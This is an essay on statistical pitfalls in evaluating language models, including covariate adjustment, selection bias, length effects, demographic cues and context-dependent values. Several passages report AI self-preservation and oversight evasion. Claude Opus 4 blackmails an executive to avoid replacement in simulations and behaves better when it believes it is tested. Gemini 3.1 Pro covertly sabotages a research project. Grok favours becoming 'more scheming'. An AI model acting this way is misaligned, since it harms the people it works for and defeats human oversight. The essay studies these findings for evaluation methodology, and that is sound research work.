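Adjustment becomes much riskier when researchers choose it after seeing the results. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, simulated experiments with two groups of 20 people and no true difference between them. They assigned each person a gender at random, then analyzed the data ignoring gender, adjusting for it, and letting the effect differ by gender. At least one of the three analyses was significant in 11.7% of the simulations, more than double the nominal 5%. Adding three other common kinds of flexibility (a second outcome, a few extra participants, and an optional third condition) raised the rate to 61%.

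They also ran a real experiment in which students listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental track, then gave their dates of birth. After adjusting for the age of each student's father, the researchers found that the students who heard the Beatles song were almost a year and a half younger than the others, with p = 0.040. Without the adjustment, p was 0.33.

The result is false, because a song can't change anyone's date of birth. But adjusting for father's age sounds sensible, since older students tend to have older fathers. Simmons and colleagues then revealed that they had also recorded the mothers' ages, the students' politics, their views on computers, their guesses about Canadian quarterbacks and several other variables, any of which could have served as a covariate.

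Evaluators of language models have a similar range of analyses to choose from. If they can either adjust for or leave out each of four variables (a prompt's length, topic, formality and reading level), they have 16 possible analyses of the doctor interaction.

Simmons and colleagues want researchers who adjust for a covariate to report the unadjusted result too. The unadjusted result can still be wrong, as it is for models C and D, where it has the wrong sign. In a randomized or crossed design, the two results should be similar, so a finding that depends on the covariate is suspect. When the groups differ for other reasons, readers should expect the results to diverge, and the evaluators have to explain why the covariate is a confounder.

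### Does Grok prefer misaligned traits?

A survey from late 2025 asked 22 models from five companies how they would feel about being modified to have more or less of each of 173 traits, such as honesty, deceptiveness and obedience. The models answered on a scale from 1 (strongly opposes) to 5 (strongly wants). The survey's author gave each trait an alignment score, then calculated the correlation between those scores and each model's answers. The correlation was between about 0.6 and 0.7 for Anthropic's models and 0.04 for xAI's Grok 4.1.

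"Deceptive" is also an unpleasant word, so a model might oppose it for that reason alone. The author therefore adjusted for valence, using published ratings of how pleasant people find each word. The correlations for the other companies' models fell by 31% to 77% but stayed positive. The correlations for all six Grok models became negative, four of them significantly. The author concluded that Grok models prefer misaligned traits after accounting for their liking for pleasant words.

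The adjusted figure is a partial correlation. If *x* is a trait's alignment score, *y* the model's answer and *v* the word's valence, it is

r_xy·v = (r_xy − r_xv × r_yv) / √( (1 − r_xv²)(1 − r_yv²) )

The partial correlation is positive if r_xy is larger than r_xv × r_yv, the correlation that valence alone would produce, and negative if it is smaller. Suppose alignment and valence have a correlation of 0.7, and a model's answers have a correlation of 0.2 with valence and 0.04 with alignment. Valence alone would produce a correlation of 0.14 between the answers and alignment. The actual correlation is lower, so the partial correlation is −0.14, even though the answers are almost unrelated to alignment.

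A negative partial correlation means that among equally pleasant words, the model tends to favor those with lower alignment scores. The result depends on traits whose pleasantness and alignment scores diverge. The alignment scores heavily favor human control, so words like "submissive" probably score high on alignment but low on pleasantness. Most models in the survey were lukewarm or negative about such traits. A Grok model could therefore get a negative partial correlation by rejecting "submissive" rather than by favoring "treacherous".

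Valence is also probably not just a confounder. People find "deceptive" unpleasant largely because deception does harm, which is also why it has a low alignment score. Adjusting for valence therefore removes some of the alignment that the survey was meant to measure. The adjustment may also miss some of the effect of valence, because the ratings come from people and are only a rough guide to how a model treats a word. As in the ice cream example, some of the positive correlation that remains for other models may be due to valence. Imprecise ratings can't explain Grok's negative values, since a better measure of valence would usually make them even lower.

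The answers to individual questions are easier to interpret. Every model outside the Grok family opposed becoming "more scheming", while the version of Grok 4.1 without extended reasoning gave it average ratings of up to 4.2 out of 5. This difference is unusual with or without an adjustment. Evaluators could test the effect of valence directly by describing the same trait in pleasant and unpleasant words, such as "cooperative" and "submissive".

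The survey also shows how much depends on counting clustered answers correctly. It reported that Claude Opus 4.5 follows the alignment scores more closely than Claude Opus 4.1, with correlations of 0.723 and 0.615. Analysts usually compare two correlations by applying Fisher's transformation, ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which makes the chance errors roughly follow a bell curve. The transformed values are 0.914 and 0.717, and for separate samples of size n, their difference has a standard error of √(2/(n − 3)).

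| What counts as one observation | n | Standard error | z | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each answer | about 1,700 | 0.034 | 5.7 | about 0.00000001 |
| Each trait in one direction | 346 | 0.076 | 2.6 | 0.01 |
| Each trait | 173 | 0.108 | 1.8 | 0.07 |

The main results use the first row, although the author acknowledges that repeated answers to one question aren't independent. The third row is the most defensible, because a model that answers in favor of being more honest will almost always answer against being less honest. Even 173 may overstate the number of independent observations, since the list includes near-synonyms such as "dishonest", "deceptive", "duplicitous" and "insincere". Both models rated the same traits, so a paired analysis might recover some precision. The gap between Grok 4.1 and the Claude models is far too large for these issues to matter.

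### 309,815 conversations

Anthropic's July 2026 study, *Claude's values across models and languages*, had so much data that chance hardly mattered. It drew 309,815 conversations in equal numbers from three Claude models and 20 languages, about 5,000 for each pairing of model and language. Anthropic marked which of 339 values Claude expressed in each conversation, then reduced the values to four axes, including one from deference to caution and another from warmth to rigor. It adjusted for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed.

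The models' average positions were mostly between 0.08 and 0.24 standard deviations from the overall average. With about 103,000 conversations per model, the standard error of each average is around 0.003. On the first axis, Sonnet 4.6 leaned toward deference by 0.14 and Opus 4.7 toward caution by 0.24. The gap between them, 0.38, is more than 80 times its standard error. Even if many conversations came from the same users and the design effect were 10, the gap would be about 27 times its standard error.

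A statistically certain gap can still be small. If positions on the axis follow a bell curve, a random conversation with Opus 4.7 is more cautious than a random one with Sonnet 4.6 about 61% of the time. Anthropic describes the differences between models as small compared with the variation between conversations.

At this sample size, the finding is only as reliable as the labels and the adjustments. According to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, Anthropic labeled the values with Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models under study. Suppose it rates Hindi responses 0.05 standard deviations warmer than equivalent Russian ones. Each language has about 15,500 conversations and a standard error of 0.008, so this bias alone would shift Hindi's score by about six standard errors. Anthropic reviewed labels by hand and checked them on 800 conversations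 translated into eight languages, but doesn't rule out remaining bias.

The adjustments also rely on Claude's labels for task and topic. People can often choose which model to use, and someone who wants a tough critique of a business plan may choose a different one from someone who wants encouragement. If the labels capture such differences between users only roughly, some of their effect will remain in the comparison between models, however many conversations Anthropic collects.

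Users' values are the most difficult of the three covariates. A good reason to adjust for them is that Anthropic found, in its earlier work on Claude's values, that the model is disproportionately likely to mirror the values a user expresses, so a model with warmer users would look warmer.

But users may also respond to the model. If Sonnet 4.6 opens with encouragement, the user may become friendlier, and Sonnet may then mirror that. When the labels cover the whole conversation, the user's warmth is partly a mediator, and adjusting for it removes some of the difference that users experience. The user's warmth is also a collider, because it depends on both the model and the person. Users who stay warm through Opus 4.7's criticism are probably warmer people than those who are equally warm with Sonnet. The adjusted comparison would match unusually warm Opus users with ordinary Sonnet users,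 which could make Opus look warmer than it is.

Anthropic could avoid most of this by adjusting only for values in the user's first message, which the model could not have influenced. Sending the same opening messages to all three models would be better still. To test for differences between languages, it could translate the requests and compare Claude's new answers, as Garg and colleagues did with refusals. Its check on translated conversations tested the labels, but not whether Claude gives a Hindi speaker a warmer answer to the same request.

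### Sorting answers by whether they mention a test

If a model behaves well only when it recognizes a test, its evaluation results are falsely reassuring. Sorting a model's answers by whether they mention being tested, in order to trust the ones that don't, conditions on the model's own behavior.

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) ran simulations in which Claude Opus 4 managed email at a fictional company. The model found messages revealing that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. One experiment added a notice telling the model that it was in either an evaluation or a real deployment, and should first consider which. The results over 500 runs were as follows.

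| What the model stated | Runs | Blackmailed |
|---|---|---|
| The situation is real | 107 | 59 (55.1%) |
| It is an evaluation | 324 | 21 (6.5%) |

In the other 69 runs, it took no position. The 49-point gap is nearly ten standard errors wide, so chance can't explain it. Differences between prompts can't explain it either, because every run used the same prompt.

Something earlier in the model's reasoning could still lead to both the statement and the action. If the model begins by noting how contrived the emails are, it may be more likely to say "this is a test" and also less likely to blackmail, even if the statement itself has no effect on the action. Anthropic cautions that a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process behind its answer, and says it can't be sure what the split means.

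Later research supports that caution. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) found that refusals and remarks about being tested partly share an internal cause in one open model. When the researchers suppressed that cause, refusals dropped, but the remarks explained only 4–10% of the drop. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* also found that a model can internally distinguish tests from real use while rarely mentioning the difference.

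Anthropic's experiment gives clearer evidence about the notice, because the researchers controlled whether it appeared. Without the notice, Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 86% of runs when it faced only replacement, and in 96% when its goals also conflicted with the company's. With the notice, the overall rate was between 16% and 30%, depending on how the 69 undecided runs are classified. To learn whether the statement matters, evaluators could begin the model's reasoning with a randomly chosen one of the two statements, though this would measure the effect of the words rather than of a belief.

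Comparing two models in this way is even riskier. Suppose models C and D each take a blackmail test 100 times. Each detects the test in 50 runs and never blackmails in those runs. Each blackmails in 20 of the other 50. The only difference is that C mentions the test every time it detects it, while D does so only half the time.

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 20 of 100 (20%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
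| Runs that don't mention a test | 20 of 50 (40%) | 20 of 75 (27%) |

Evaluators who discard the runs that mention a test would report that C blackmails much more than D, even though the models act identically. The reported difference arises because C is more likely to mention a test it has detected.

The size of this error has a simple formula. Let T be 1 for runs that show the trait and K be 1 for runs that the evaluators keep. The rate among the kept runs minus the rate among all runs is

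E[TK]/E[K] − E[T] = Cov(T, K)/P(K = 1)

It is zero only if keeping a run is unrelated to the trait. For C it is 20 points, and for D about 7.

*Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (Pan and Pan, 2026) derives this formula for tests of whether a model's written reasoning matches the way it reaches its answer. Some researchers run these tests only on questions the model answered correctly. Pan and Pan gave GLM-5.3 1,000 arithmetic problems, changed part of each one, and checked whether the answer changed as it should. Keeping only the problems it first answered correctly raised the model's score by 7.4 points. About 43% of that increase reflected differences in the number of operations, since longer problems lowered both correctness and the score. The cause of the rest has not been established. The same selection also raised the scores of all three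 other systems they tested. Pan and Pan recommend including every answer whenever researchers can score it.

Splits like these also leave small groups. In Lynch, Hughes and colleagues' *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged a simulated research project in 11 of 20 runs: 7 of the 12 where it mentioned a possible evaluation and 4 of the 8 where it didn't. That gap is in the opposite direction to the one for Opus 4, but its 95% interval is about −36 to 53 points, and Lynch and colleagues call it weak evidence. They also note that Gemini 3.1 Pro, which sabotaged covertly far more than the other 11 models, mentioned evaluations most. That pattern rests on one unusual model, however many runs each model has, and they can't rule out a common cause.

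### Should evaluators control for answer length?

Answer length is the most contested covariate in evaluations scored by a language model, which can mistake length for quality. *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (2025) tested eight such scorers on examples designed to trigger four kinds of bias. Length misled them most, with biased judgments on 31.3% of examples, compared with 15.0% for emotional tone, 12.9% for the order of the answers and 12.5% for claims about what most people prefer. Those scorers are now old, but the risk remains for any scorer that nobody has checked for this bias. If model D writes twice as much as model C and the scorer rewards length, D's higher score may be an artifact of length.

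Adjusting for response length can mislead because some of the behavior being measured adds length, such as warning users or explaining why they are wrong. In Anthropic's study, Opus 4.7 leaned toward both caution and depth, while Sonnet 4.6 leaned toward deference and brevity. Adjusting for length would probably shrink the difference in caution, partly by discounting the warnings that make Opus 4.7 more cautious.

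Matching answers by length also selects on the models' behavior. If model C usually writes 150 words and model D usually writes 300, comparing their 200-word answers sets C's longer answers against D's shorter ones. Both models may write more when a question is harder, in which case the comparison would set C's answers to harder questions against D's answers to easier ones.

Both sides are partly right, because length can affect a score in two ways. It can mislead the scorer, or it can add content that belongs in the score. A regression on length removes both effects. To isolate the first, evaluators can lengthen a set of answers without adding substance and see how much the scores rise. If padding barely changes the scores, there is little reason to adjust for length. If it changes them a lot, it is better to fix the scoring instructions or have people score a sample, since a correction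 for padding won't be accurate for every kind of answer.

Whether to adjust also depends on the purpose of the comparison. A customer choosing between C and D will receive answers at whatever length each model writes, so the unadjusted gap is the relevant one, provided the scorer is sound. A developer who wants to know whether D is cautious or merely wordy could hold length roughly constant by asking both models for answers of about 150 words, though this tests how the models behave with that instruction rather than without it.

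## Is the model responding to the group or to the wording that signals it?

Suppose all 20 doctor prompts open with "As a physician, I'm certain that". Model A might be deferring to physicians, or it might be deferring to anyone who sounds certain. New prompts with the same opening would reproduce the 35-point gap in either case, so the evaluators couldn't use them to determine which explanation is right.

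A model can infer a user's profession only from text, and the wording that signals the profession also changes the prompt in other ways. The physician opening makes the prompt longer and more formal, and it makes a medical reading of the question more likely. It also hints at the answer the user expects, because people seldom mention their credentials before a claim unless they want others to accept it. "I've just come off a night shift on the cardiology ward" signals a similar profession, but it sounds tired and informal and makes no appeal to authority. If A defers after the physician opening but not after the night-shift one, "A defers to doctors" is a poor description of its behavior.

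Psychologists had similar trouble with priming, in which exposure to words or images related to an idea is supposed to change people's behavior. In a 1996 study, people who had read words associated with old age walked more slowly as they left the laboratory. *Behavioral Priming* (Doyen, Klein and colleagues, 2012) repeated the study with automatic timing and a larger sample, and found no effect. The researchers then led half of their experimenters to expect slow walking and half to expect the opposite, and the effect appeared only when the experimenters expected it. *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects* (Harris, Coburn and colleagues, 2013) tested twice whether words like "strive" improve performance on a hard task, and found no improvement either time. *Selection Bias, Vote Counting, and Money-Priming Effects* (Vadillo, Hardwicke and Shanks, 2016) found signs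 that selective publication, selective reporting or p-hacking had distorted research on whether reminders of money change behavior.

Language models compute each word from the text before it, so there is no doubt that priming can affect them, but studies of them can have the same weaknesses as the original priming research. If a study uses only one list of words to represent old age, or one sentence to represent doctors, it can't separate the effect of the idea from the effect of the wording. If researchers can choose among many cues and outcomes after seeing the results, some combination will probably show an effect. Experimenters' expectations can also influence the results, since an evaluator who expects A to defer to doctors may write the doctor prompts more insistently than the rest.

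### Four ways to signal the same group

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested whether different cues for the same group lead to the same conclusions. They asked three models (GPT-5.2, Llama-3.1 8B and OLMo2 7B) for advice about symptoms, salaries and the law, choosing questions whose right answer doesn't depend on the user's race or gender. They signaled the user's identity in up to four ways. The table also shows how often GPT-5.2 guessed that the user was Black when asked to guess the user's race.

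| Type of cue | How it signals a Black user | GPT-5.2 guesses "Black" |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | A memory note says that the user is Black | 99.3% |
| Name | A memory note gives a name such as Tyrone | 8.6% to 35.6%, depending on the list of names |
| Dialect | The request is in African American Vernacular English | 9.7% |
| Earlier conversation | A Black user's past chat comes before the request | under 2% |

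The experiment used 14.8 million prompts, but most of that number comes from combining about 14,000 requests with many names and conversations. The requests came from fewer than 500 templates.

For each request, the researchers subtracted the model's average answer without a cue from its average answer with one. They then calculated how closely these shifts matched across requests.

| Shifts compared | Average correlation |
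|---|---|
| Black and White users, same cue | 0.98 |
| Same group, different lists of names | 0.99 |
| Same group, names and explicit statements | 0.84 |
| Black users, dialect and other cues | 0.49 |
| Same group, different types of cue overall | 0.66 |

The type of cue therefore affected the pattern of answers more than the group did. One likely reason is that a memory note changes the prompt in nearly the same way whichever name it contains. Suppose each shift is the sum of a format effect, which is identical for both groups, and an unrelated group effect. If the shifts vary equally in both groups, their correlation equals the format's share of the variance. A correlation of 0.98 would then mean the format accounts for 98% of the variance and the group for 2%.

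These correlations don't show that the models treat the groups equally. If a model recommended $1,000 less to every Black user, the correlation between the groups would still be perfect, because a shift that is the same for every request doesn't change the correlation. All the shifts are also measured from the same no-cue answers, so chance errors in those answers tend to push the correlations up.

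To measure bias, Tonneau and colleagues compared average outcomes for Black and White users, and for men and women, in nine combinations of model and topic. For both race and gender, at least two cues gave differences in opposite directions in eight of the nine combinations, with 95% intervals that didn't overlap. An auditor who used only one cue would get the direction wrong in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender, if the direction found with most cues is treated as correct.

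The majority is a weak reference. If seven cues each pointed in a random direction, an average of 34% would disagree with the majority, so the cues for race agreed only slightly more than they would by chance. The count also appears to treat the three lists of names as separate cues. Because the lists gave nearly identical results, this would pull the majority toward the result for names.

Many of the disagreements also involve very small gaps. Names and earlier conversations usually produced little or no average difference between Black and White users, so the direction of the difference hardly matters. Dialect and explicit statements more often produced a clear difference.

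The best evidence that wording can matter by itself comes from OLMo2. When asked, it never identified a user as Black from the dialect, yet its advice differed more by dialect than that of the other two models. The dialect changed the advice without any detectable inference about race, although a model's answer about race is only a rough guide to what affects its other answers. Reading level, a measure based on word and sentence length, also predicted the answers in all nine combinations of model and topic.

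In the same regressions, the race a model guessed generally had a larger effect than the race the cue signaled. But the guess mediates the cue's effect on the advice, so the small coefficients for signaled race don't show that the signal had little influence.

Giving worse advice to people who write in a particular dialect is a fault whether or not the model infers their race, because those users are worse off either way. An auditor can conclude directly from the test that the model gives worse advice in that dialect, but the claim that it gives worse advice to Black users also depends on how many of them write to it that way.

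### The same choice in a news article and a vlog

A prompt can also change a model's answers without signaling anything about the user. This matters for a prominent claim that models have stable values of their own. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes, drawn from a list of 500 that ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting the Earth. They gave each outcome *x* an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), and fitted these numbers so that the chance of choosing *x* over *y* was

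P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

where Φ turns a distance on the bell curve into a probability. The formula fitted larger models' choices better. The largest models also rarely contradicted themselves by preferring x to y, y to z and z to x, with an estimated probability below 1% for a random set of three outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge in models as they grow, and used the utilities to calculate exchange rates, such as how many lives in one country a model would trade for one life in another.

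The researchers also checked whether the utilities depended on the wording. In GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the utilities remained strongly correlated when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the question, relabeled the options or put unrelated software logs before the question.

All those checks left the model's task unchanged. Trhlik and colleagues varied it. They asked five models to make the same choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script, or with no task stated. The models made more than 1.2 million choices in total.

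In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six questions. Four were subjective, such as which country has better vibes, and two were objective, such as which has the higher life expectancy. The models' choices differed significantly between contexts in 111 of 300 comparisons (five models, six questions and ten pairs of contexts), or 37%. About 15 would differ significantly by chance. The rate was 40% for subjective questions and 31% for objective ones. For Llama-3.3-70B, the researchers also measured the effect of paraphrasing the prompt and of changing the temperature.

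| What changed | Significant comparisons |
|---|---|
| Context | 22 of 60 (37%) |
| Paraphrase | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| Temperature | 8 of 150 (5%) |

The temperature figure is what chance alone would produce. The paraphrasing figure comes from few comparisons, but it is well below the context figure.

On the subjective questions, all five models ranked countries in the Global North higher when the prompt had no stated task than they did on average across contexts. They ranked countries in the Global South higher in vlog scripts. An auditor who used only prompts with no stated task would therefore tend to overestimate how much these models favor the North in general.

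In the other experiment, the models chose between 50 outcomes like those in *Utility Engineering*. The overall order barely changed between contexts (average correlation 0.96), but on average across the models, 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a change to an AI's own values above preventing one human death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a vlog script and for none in the other three contexts.

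Exchange rates changed more. For each pair of outcomes, Trhlik and colleagues divided one utility by the other in every context, then compared the largest ratio with the smallest. For the median pair, the largest was 2.47 times the smallest. That figure compares the two most extreme of five contexts, so adding contexts would tend to raise it, as would chance errors in the utilities. Between two contexts, the typical change was a factor of 1.55. Some changes were much larger, including a factor of 38 or more for one pair in twenty. These probably reflect utilities close to zero, since dividing by a number near zero magnifies small errors.

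The two studies are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. When a list contains both a free kayak and an asteroid impact, any two sensible sets of utilities will be highly correlated, even if they rank similar outcomes differently. A correlation of 0.96 is therefore good evidence that models consistently prefer saving lives to receiving money, but weak evidence that they consistently value one group's lives above another's. The most controversial findings of Mazeika and colleagues were about these comparisons between groups.

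### What happens when a model can say "no preference"?

The comparison of lives in different countries also depends on which answers the model can choose from. *Utility Engineering* reported that GPT-4o values lives in Pakistan more than lives in China, and lives in China more than lives in the United States. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the result depended on forcing the model to choose. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in every pair of 11 countries, using two scales. GPT-4o favored some countries over others on a four-point scale with no middle option, as in the earlier study, but chose "No preference" for every pair on a five-point scale.

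A neutral option gives a model an easy way to avoid a controversial question, and training may have made GPT-4o likely to take it, so its neutral answers don't establish that it values all lives equally or that the ranking is an illusion. Mazeika and colleagues had also presented each pair of outcomes in both orders, so a model that always picked option A would have come out as indifferent. If a model favors the same country in both orders, something about the countries is affecting its choice.

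A forced choice can make a slight tendency look like a strong preference. A person who has to pick one of two identical cups may always pick the one on the left, but it would make little sense to calculate how many right-hand cups they would trade for it. To choose between a forced choice and a five-point scale, evaluators need to know how the model will be used. A system that assigns scarce hospital beds can't answer "no preference", so a consistent tiebreaker could lead to deaths. For a chatbot that people ask for its opinion, the five-point scale is closer to real use.

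Khan and colleagues present the experiment as an example of how evaluators could manipulate a result by choosing a format. Their other tests suggest that evaluators could also skew a result by accident. Five models answered 180 survey questions, and the researchers changed only whether the options ran from high to low and whether the model replied with a number or with words. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average change in answers was often more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries whose people had answered the same survey.

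### Personality tests and questions of belief

Several studies from 2026 measured which features of a prompt affect questionnaire answers. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) gave four model families objective and opinion questions, changing the prompts in seven ways. For each question, they measured the share of prompt versions on which the model gave its most common answer. The table shows five of the seven changes.

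| Change to the prompt | Objective questions | Opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Near-synonyms | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Paraphrased instruction | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| New labels for the options | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| New layout | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| New order of options | 0.49 | 0.33 |

Opinion questions were less stable, mostly because of how the prompts presented the answers. The last row needs caution. A model gives its most common answer to a question at least as often as the correct one, so its average consistency can't be lower than its accuracy. This implies that the models answered at most 49% of the reordered objective questions correctly, which is low for tests that include school science. Either these were weak models, or the analysis sometimes compared the letters of the chosen options rather than their content, which would make a perfectly consistent model look inconsistent.

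Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, compared the effect of wording with the effect of what the test was meant to detect. Thirteen small open models answered personality questionnaires while playing five different people. The researchers combined five equivalent versions each of the person's description, the instructions, the question and the symbols for the options. They wrote the new descriptions themselves and drew the other versions from published research. With five people, that gives 5⁵ = 3,125 prompts per question. They then calculated

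artifact share = (variation due to the four kinds of wording) / (variation due to wording + variation due to the person)

The artifact share is the variation in answers explained by wording, divided by the variation explained by wording and the person together. If wording explained 30% of the variation and the person explained 20%, the artifact share would be 60%. It was above 50% for a substantial fraction of the questions, and even the largest models exceeded 50% on some questions. Changing the instructions or option symbols usually affected the answers more than paraphrasing did.

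Schwager and colleagues acknowledge that the artifact share depends on how different the five people are. Five people with similar personalities would give a high share even if the model played each one perfectly. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to the much larger models that most people use.

Other studies found more stability. In *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026), scores on two general personality questionnaires hardly changed across repeated runs and temperatures, although scores on clinical scales varied widely. Such stability is necessary, but it doesn't show that a score would stay the same under new wording. In *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026), questionnaire scores varied widely across versions of the prompt. A measure based on the models' internal activity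 was much steadier, but a steady measure can still be a poor measure of the trait.

Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave nine models seven questionnaires five times in both Chinese and English. A classifier trained on four of the runs identified the model from its answers in the remaining run more than 80% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. A classifier trained on one language identified the model in the other up to 78% of the time. The models' profiles also stayed largely the same when the instructions changed, although some scores differed. The researchers used the new instructions two months after the old ones, so updates to the models may explain some of the differences.

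The most stable results come from *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026), in which ten models chose what to do in 3,000 situations based on Reddit posts. Across five versions of the instructions, how often models chose each value varied by 2.5% on average, compared with 9.3% for scores on a standard values questionnaire. Much of that stability could come from averaging over thousands of situations, which cancels out changes in individual answers. The ten models were also almost indistinguishable, with correlations of 0.99 or more between every pair, so a stable test can still be of little use for comparing models. Each model's choices correlated only weakly with its own questionnaire scores (0.32 on average), which suggests that the two tests measure different things.

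These studies are good evidence that models have different overall profiles, but they give evaluators little reason to trust a score from one questionnaire in one format.

### Separating the cue from the group

The most direct way to find out which part of a cue a model responds to is to vary the parts separately. Suppose evaluators write 100 requests, each in four versions, so that the user is either a doctor or a bus driver and sounds either certain or unsure. Models A and B both answer all 400 prompts. The table shows an invented result for the gap between them.

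| | Sounds certain | Sounds unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 35 points | 8 points |
| Bus driver | 30 points | 5 points |

Changing the bus driver into a doctor adds 5 points to the gap when the user sounds certain and 3 when the user sounds unsure, or 4 on average. Sounding certain adds 27 points for doctors and 25 for bus drivers, or 26 on average. The original 35-point gap would then have little to do with the user being a doctor. Because every request appears in all four versions, differences in topic can't explain the result.

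The bus driver statement is a matched neutral cue, meaning it has the same form and length as the doctor cue but lacks the feature under study. It controls for the effect of mentioning any job. A job also suggests an income, a level of education and perhaps a gender, so no cue is completely neutral, and it is safer to use several comparison jobs.

Evaluators also need a baseline with no cue, because the comparison with bus drivers can't show whether A defers more than usual to doctors or less than usual to bus drivers. But models can interpret a missing cue differently. When Tonneau and colleagues asked the models to guess the race of users whose prompts contained no cue, Llama and OLMo2 nearly always answered "White", while GPT-5.2 tended to answer "Unknown". Similarly, model B might treat anyone who asks about drug doses as a doctor. Adding "I'm a doctor" would then change little, and B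 would seem not to defer more to doctors even though it does. Evaluators could detect this by using both a no-cue baseline and a matched neutral cue, because B would defer less when the user claimed to be a bus driver.

Real doctors might signal their job in many ways, so the cues in a test are a sample, just as the prompts are. If the doctor effect varies between cues with a standard deviation of 15 points, a test with a single cue has a standard error of at least 15 points for doctors in general, however many requests it includes. With five unrelated cues, the minimum falls to 15/√5, or about 7 points. Five rewordings of "I'm a doctor" would help much less, just as Tonneau and colleagues got almost the same result from each of three lists of names. A better set would include a job title, a mention of a hospital shift, medical shorthand and an earlier conversation about patients.

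Realistic cues are harder to interpret. A label such as "User is a doctor" changes little else in the prompt, but few users write that way, and an odd label may make a model more likely to treat the prompt as a test. Medical shorthand is closer to real use, but it also changes the length, tone and difficulty of the text. Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several realistic cues and, before drawing conclusions, checking how strongly each one signals the group to the model, how it changes the language, and what else it implies about the user. They also recommend reporting the result for each cue and the range across cues, because effects in opposite directions can cancel out in an average.

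Separating every feature from the group isn't always desirable. If a hospital wants to know how often A will defer to its doctors, it should test A on a sample of their messages and not adjust for the certainty they express, just as it shouldn't adjust for the medical topics they raise. It can use the crossed design to learn why A defers.

### Is dependence on context an error or part of the trait?

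Trhlik and colleagues conclude that a model's values are well defined only in the context where someone measured them. The evidence still suggests that there is something stable to measure, since the broad order of outcomes barely changed between contexts and the classifier of Shao and colleagues could usually tell models apart. But it doesn't support summarizing a model's values in one set of exchange rates.

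Evaluators can ask whether the change in the prompt gives the model a good reason to answer differently. Replacing "A to E" with "1 to 5" gives no such reason, so any shift in the answers is measurement error, and evaluators should average over several formats. A user's medical training can be a good reason to give their medical claims more weight, so a model that responds to it may be working as intended. Contexts such as news articles and vlogs are harder to classify. A writer might reasonably describe a country differently to different audiences, but it is hard to see why the monetary value of a human life should nearly double from one context to another, as it did at the median in the utility experiment.

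How to treat context also depends on the claim. If the evaluators want to know how model A behaves when it writes news articles, the effect of that context belongs in the estimate. If they want to make a claim about A in general, they need a sample of contexts, and the variation between them belongs in the standard error. Someone worried about rare but serious harm may care more about the worst context than the average.

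When evaluators compare two models, a shift that affects both equally cancels out. All five models in the country experiment moved toward the Global South in vlog scripts, and the part of that movement they shared would leave the gaps between them unchanged. The part that differed between models could change which one looks more biased. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave significantly different answers in 33 of its 60 comparisons between contexts, and Llama-3.1-8B in only 15. Kamal and colleagues also found that different models were sensitive to different changes in the prompt. To support a claim that model A defers more than model B, evaluators therefore need to report the gap in each context and use an interaction test to check whether it varies.

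A model may still have steady preferences and only be writing what it expects each audience to want. The experiments of Trhlik and colleagues can't separate these explanations. The distinction makes no difference to a patient whose doctor has received a wrong answer, but it matters a great deal to a developer trying to predict how the model will act in an untested setting. A steady preference would probably carry over, while a habit of matching the audience would change with the setting.

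## How should a subgroup comparison be planned and reported?

Evaluators can deal with most of these problems before they collect any answers. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) did so in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, an audit of racial and gender bias in hiring, lending and medical triage. They were following up Martin Lukk's study of charitable aid, in which language models favored minority applicants when rating requests one at a time but penalized some of them when ranking requests side by side. If the question format can reverse a bias, an audit that uses only one format could easily mislead.

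Vohra and Ravikiran took 12 applications without names in each of the three domains. They gave each application 40 different names, five for each combination of two genders and four racial groups, so its 40 versions differed only in the name. Five models (Kimi K3, Claude Sonnet 5, Qwen3.5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked sets of four applicants, with ties allowed. The audit took 40,726 requests.

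### One main test and 36 others

Before collecting data, the researchers chose one primary test, which was whether the gap between Black and White job applicants changes from the rating format to the ranking format. They estimated this interaction at 0.01 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.17. They didn't find the reversal that Lukk reported, but the interval is wide enough to include one of that size.

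They also planned 36 secondary comparisons. In each domain and format, they compared Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with White applicants, and women with men. They corrected all 36 together with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, and none remained significant.

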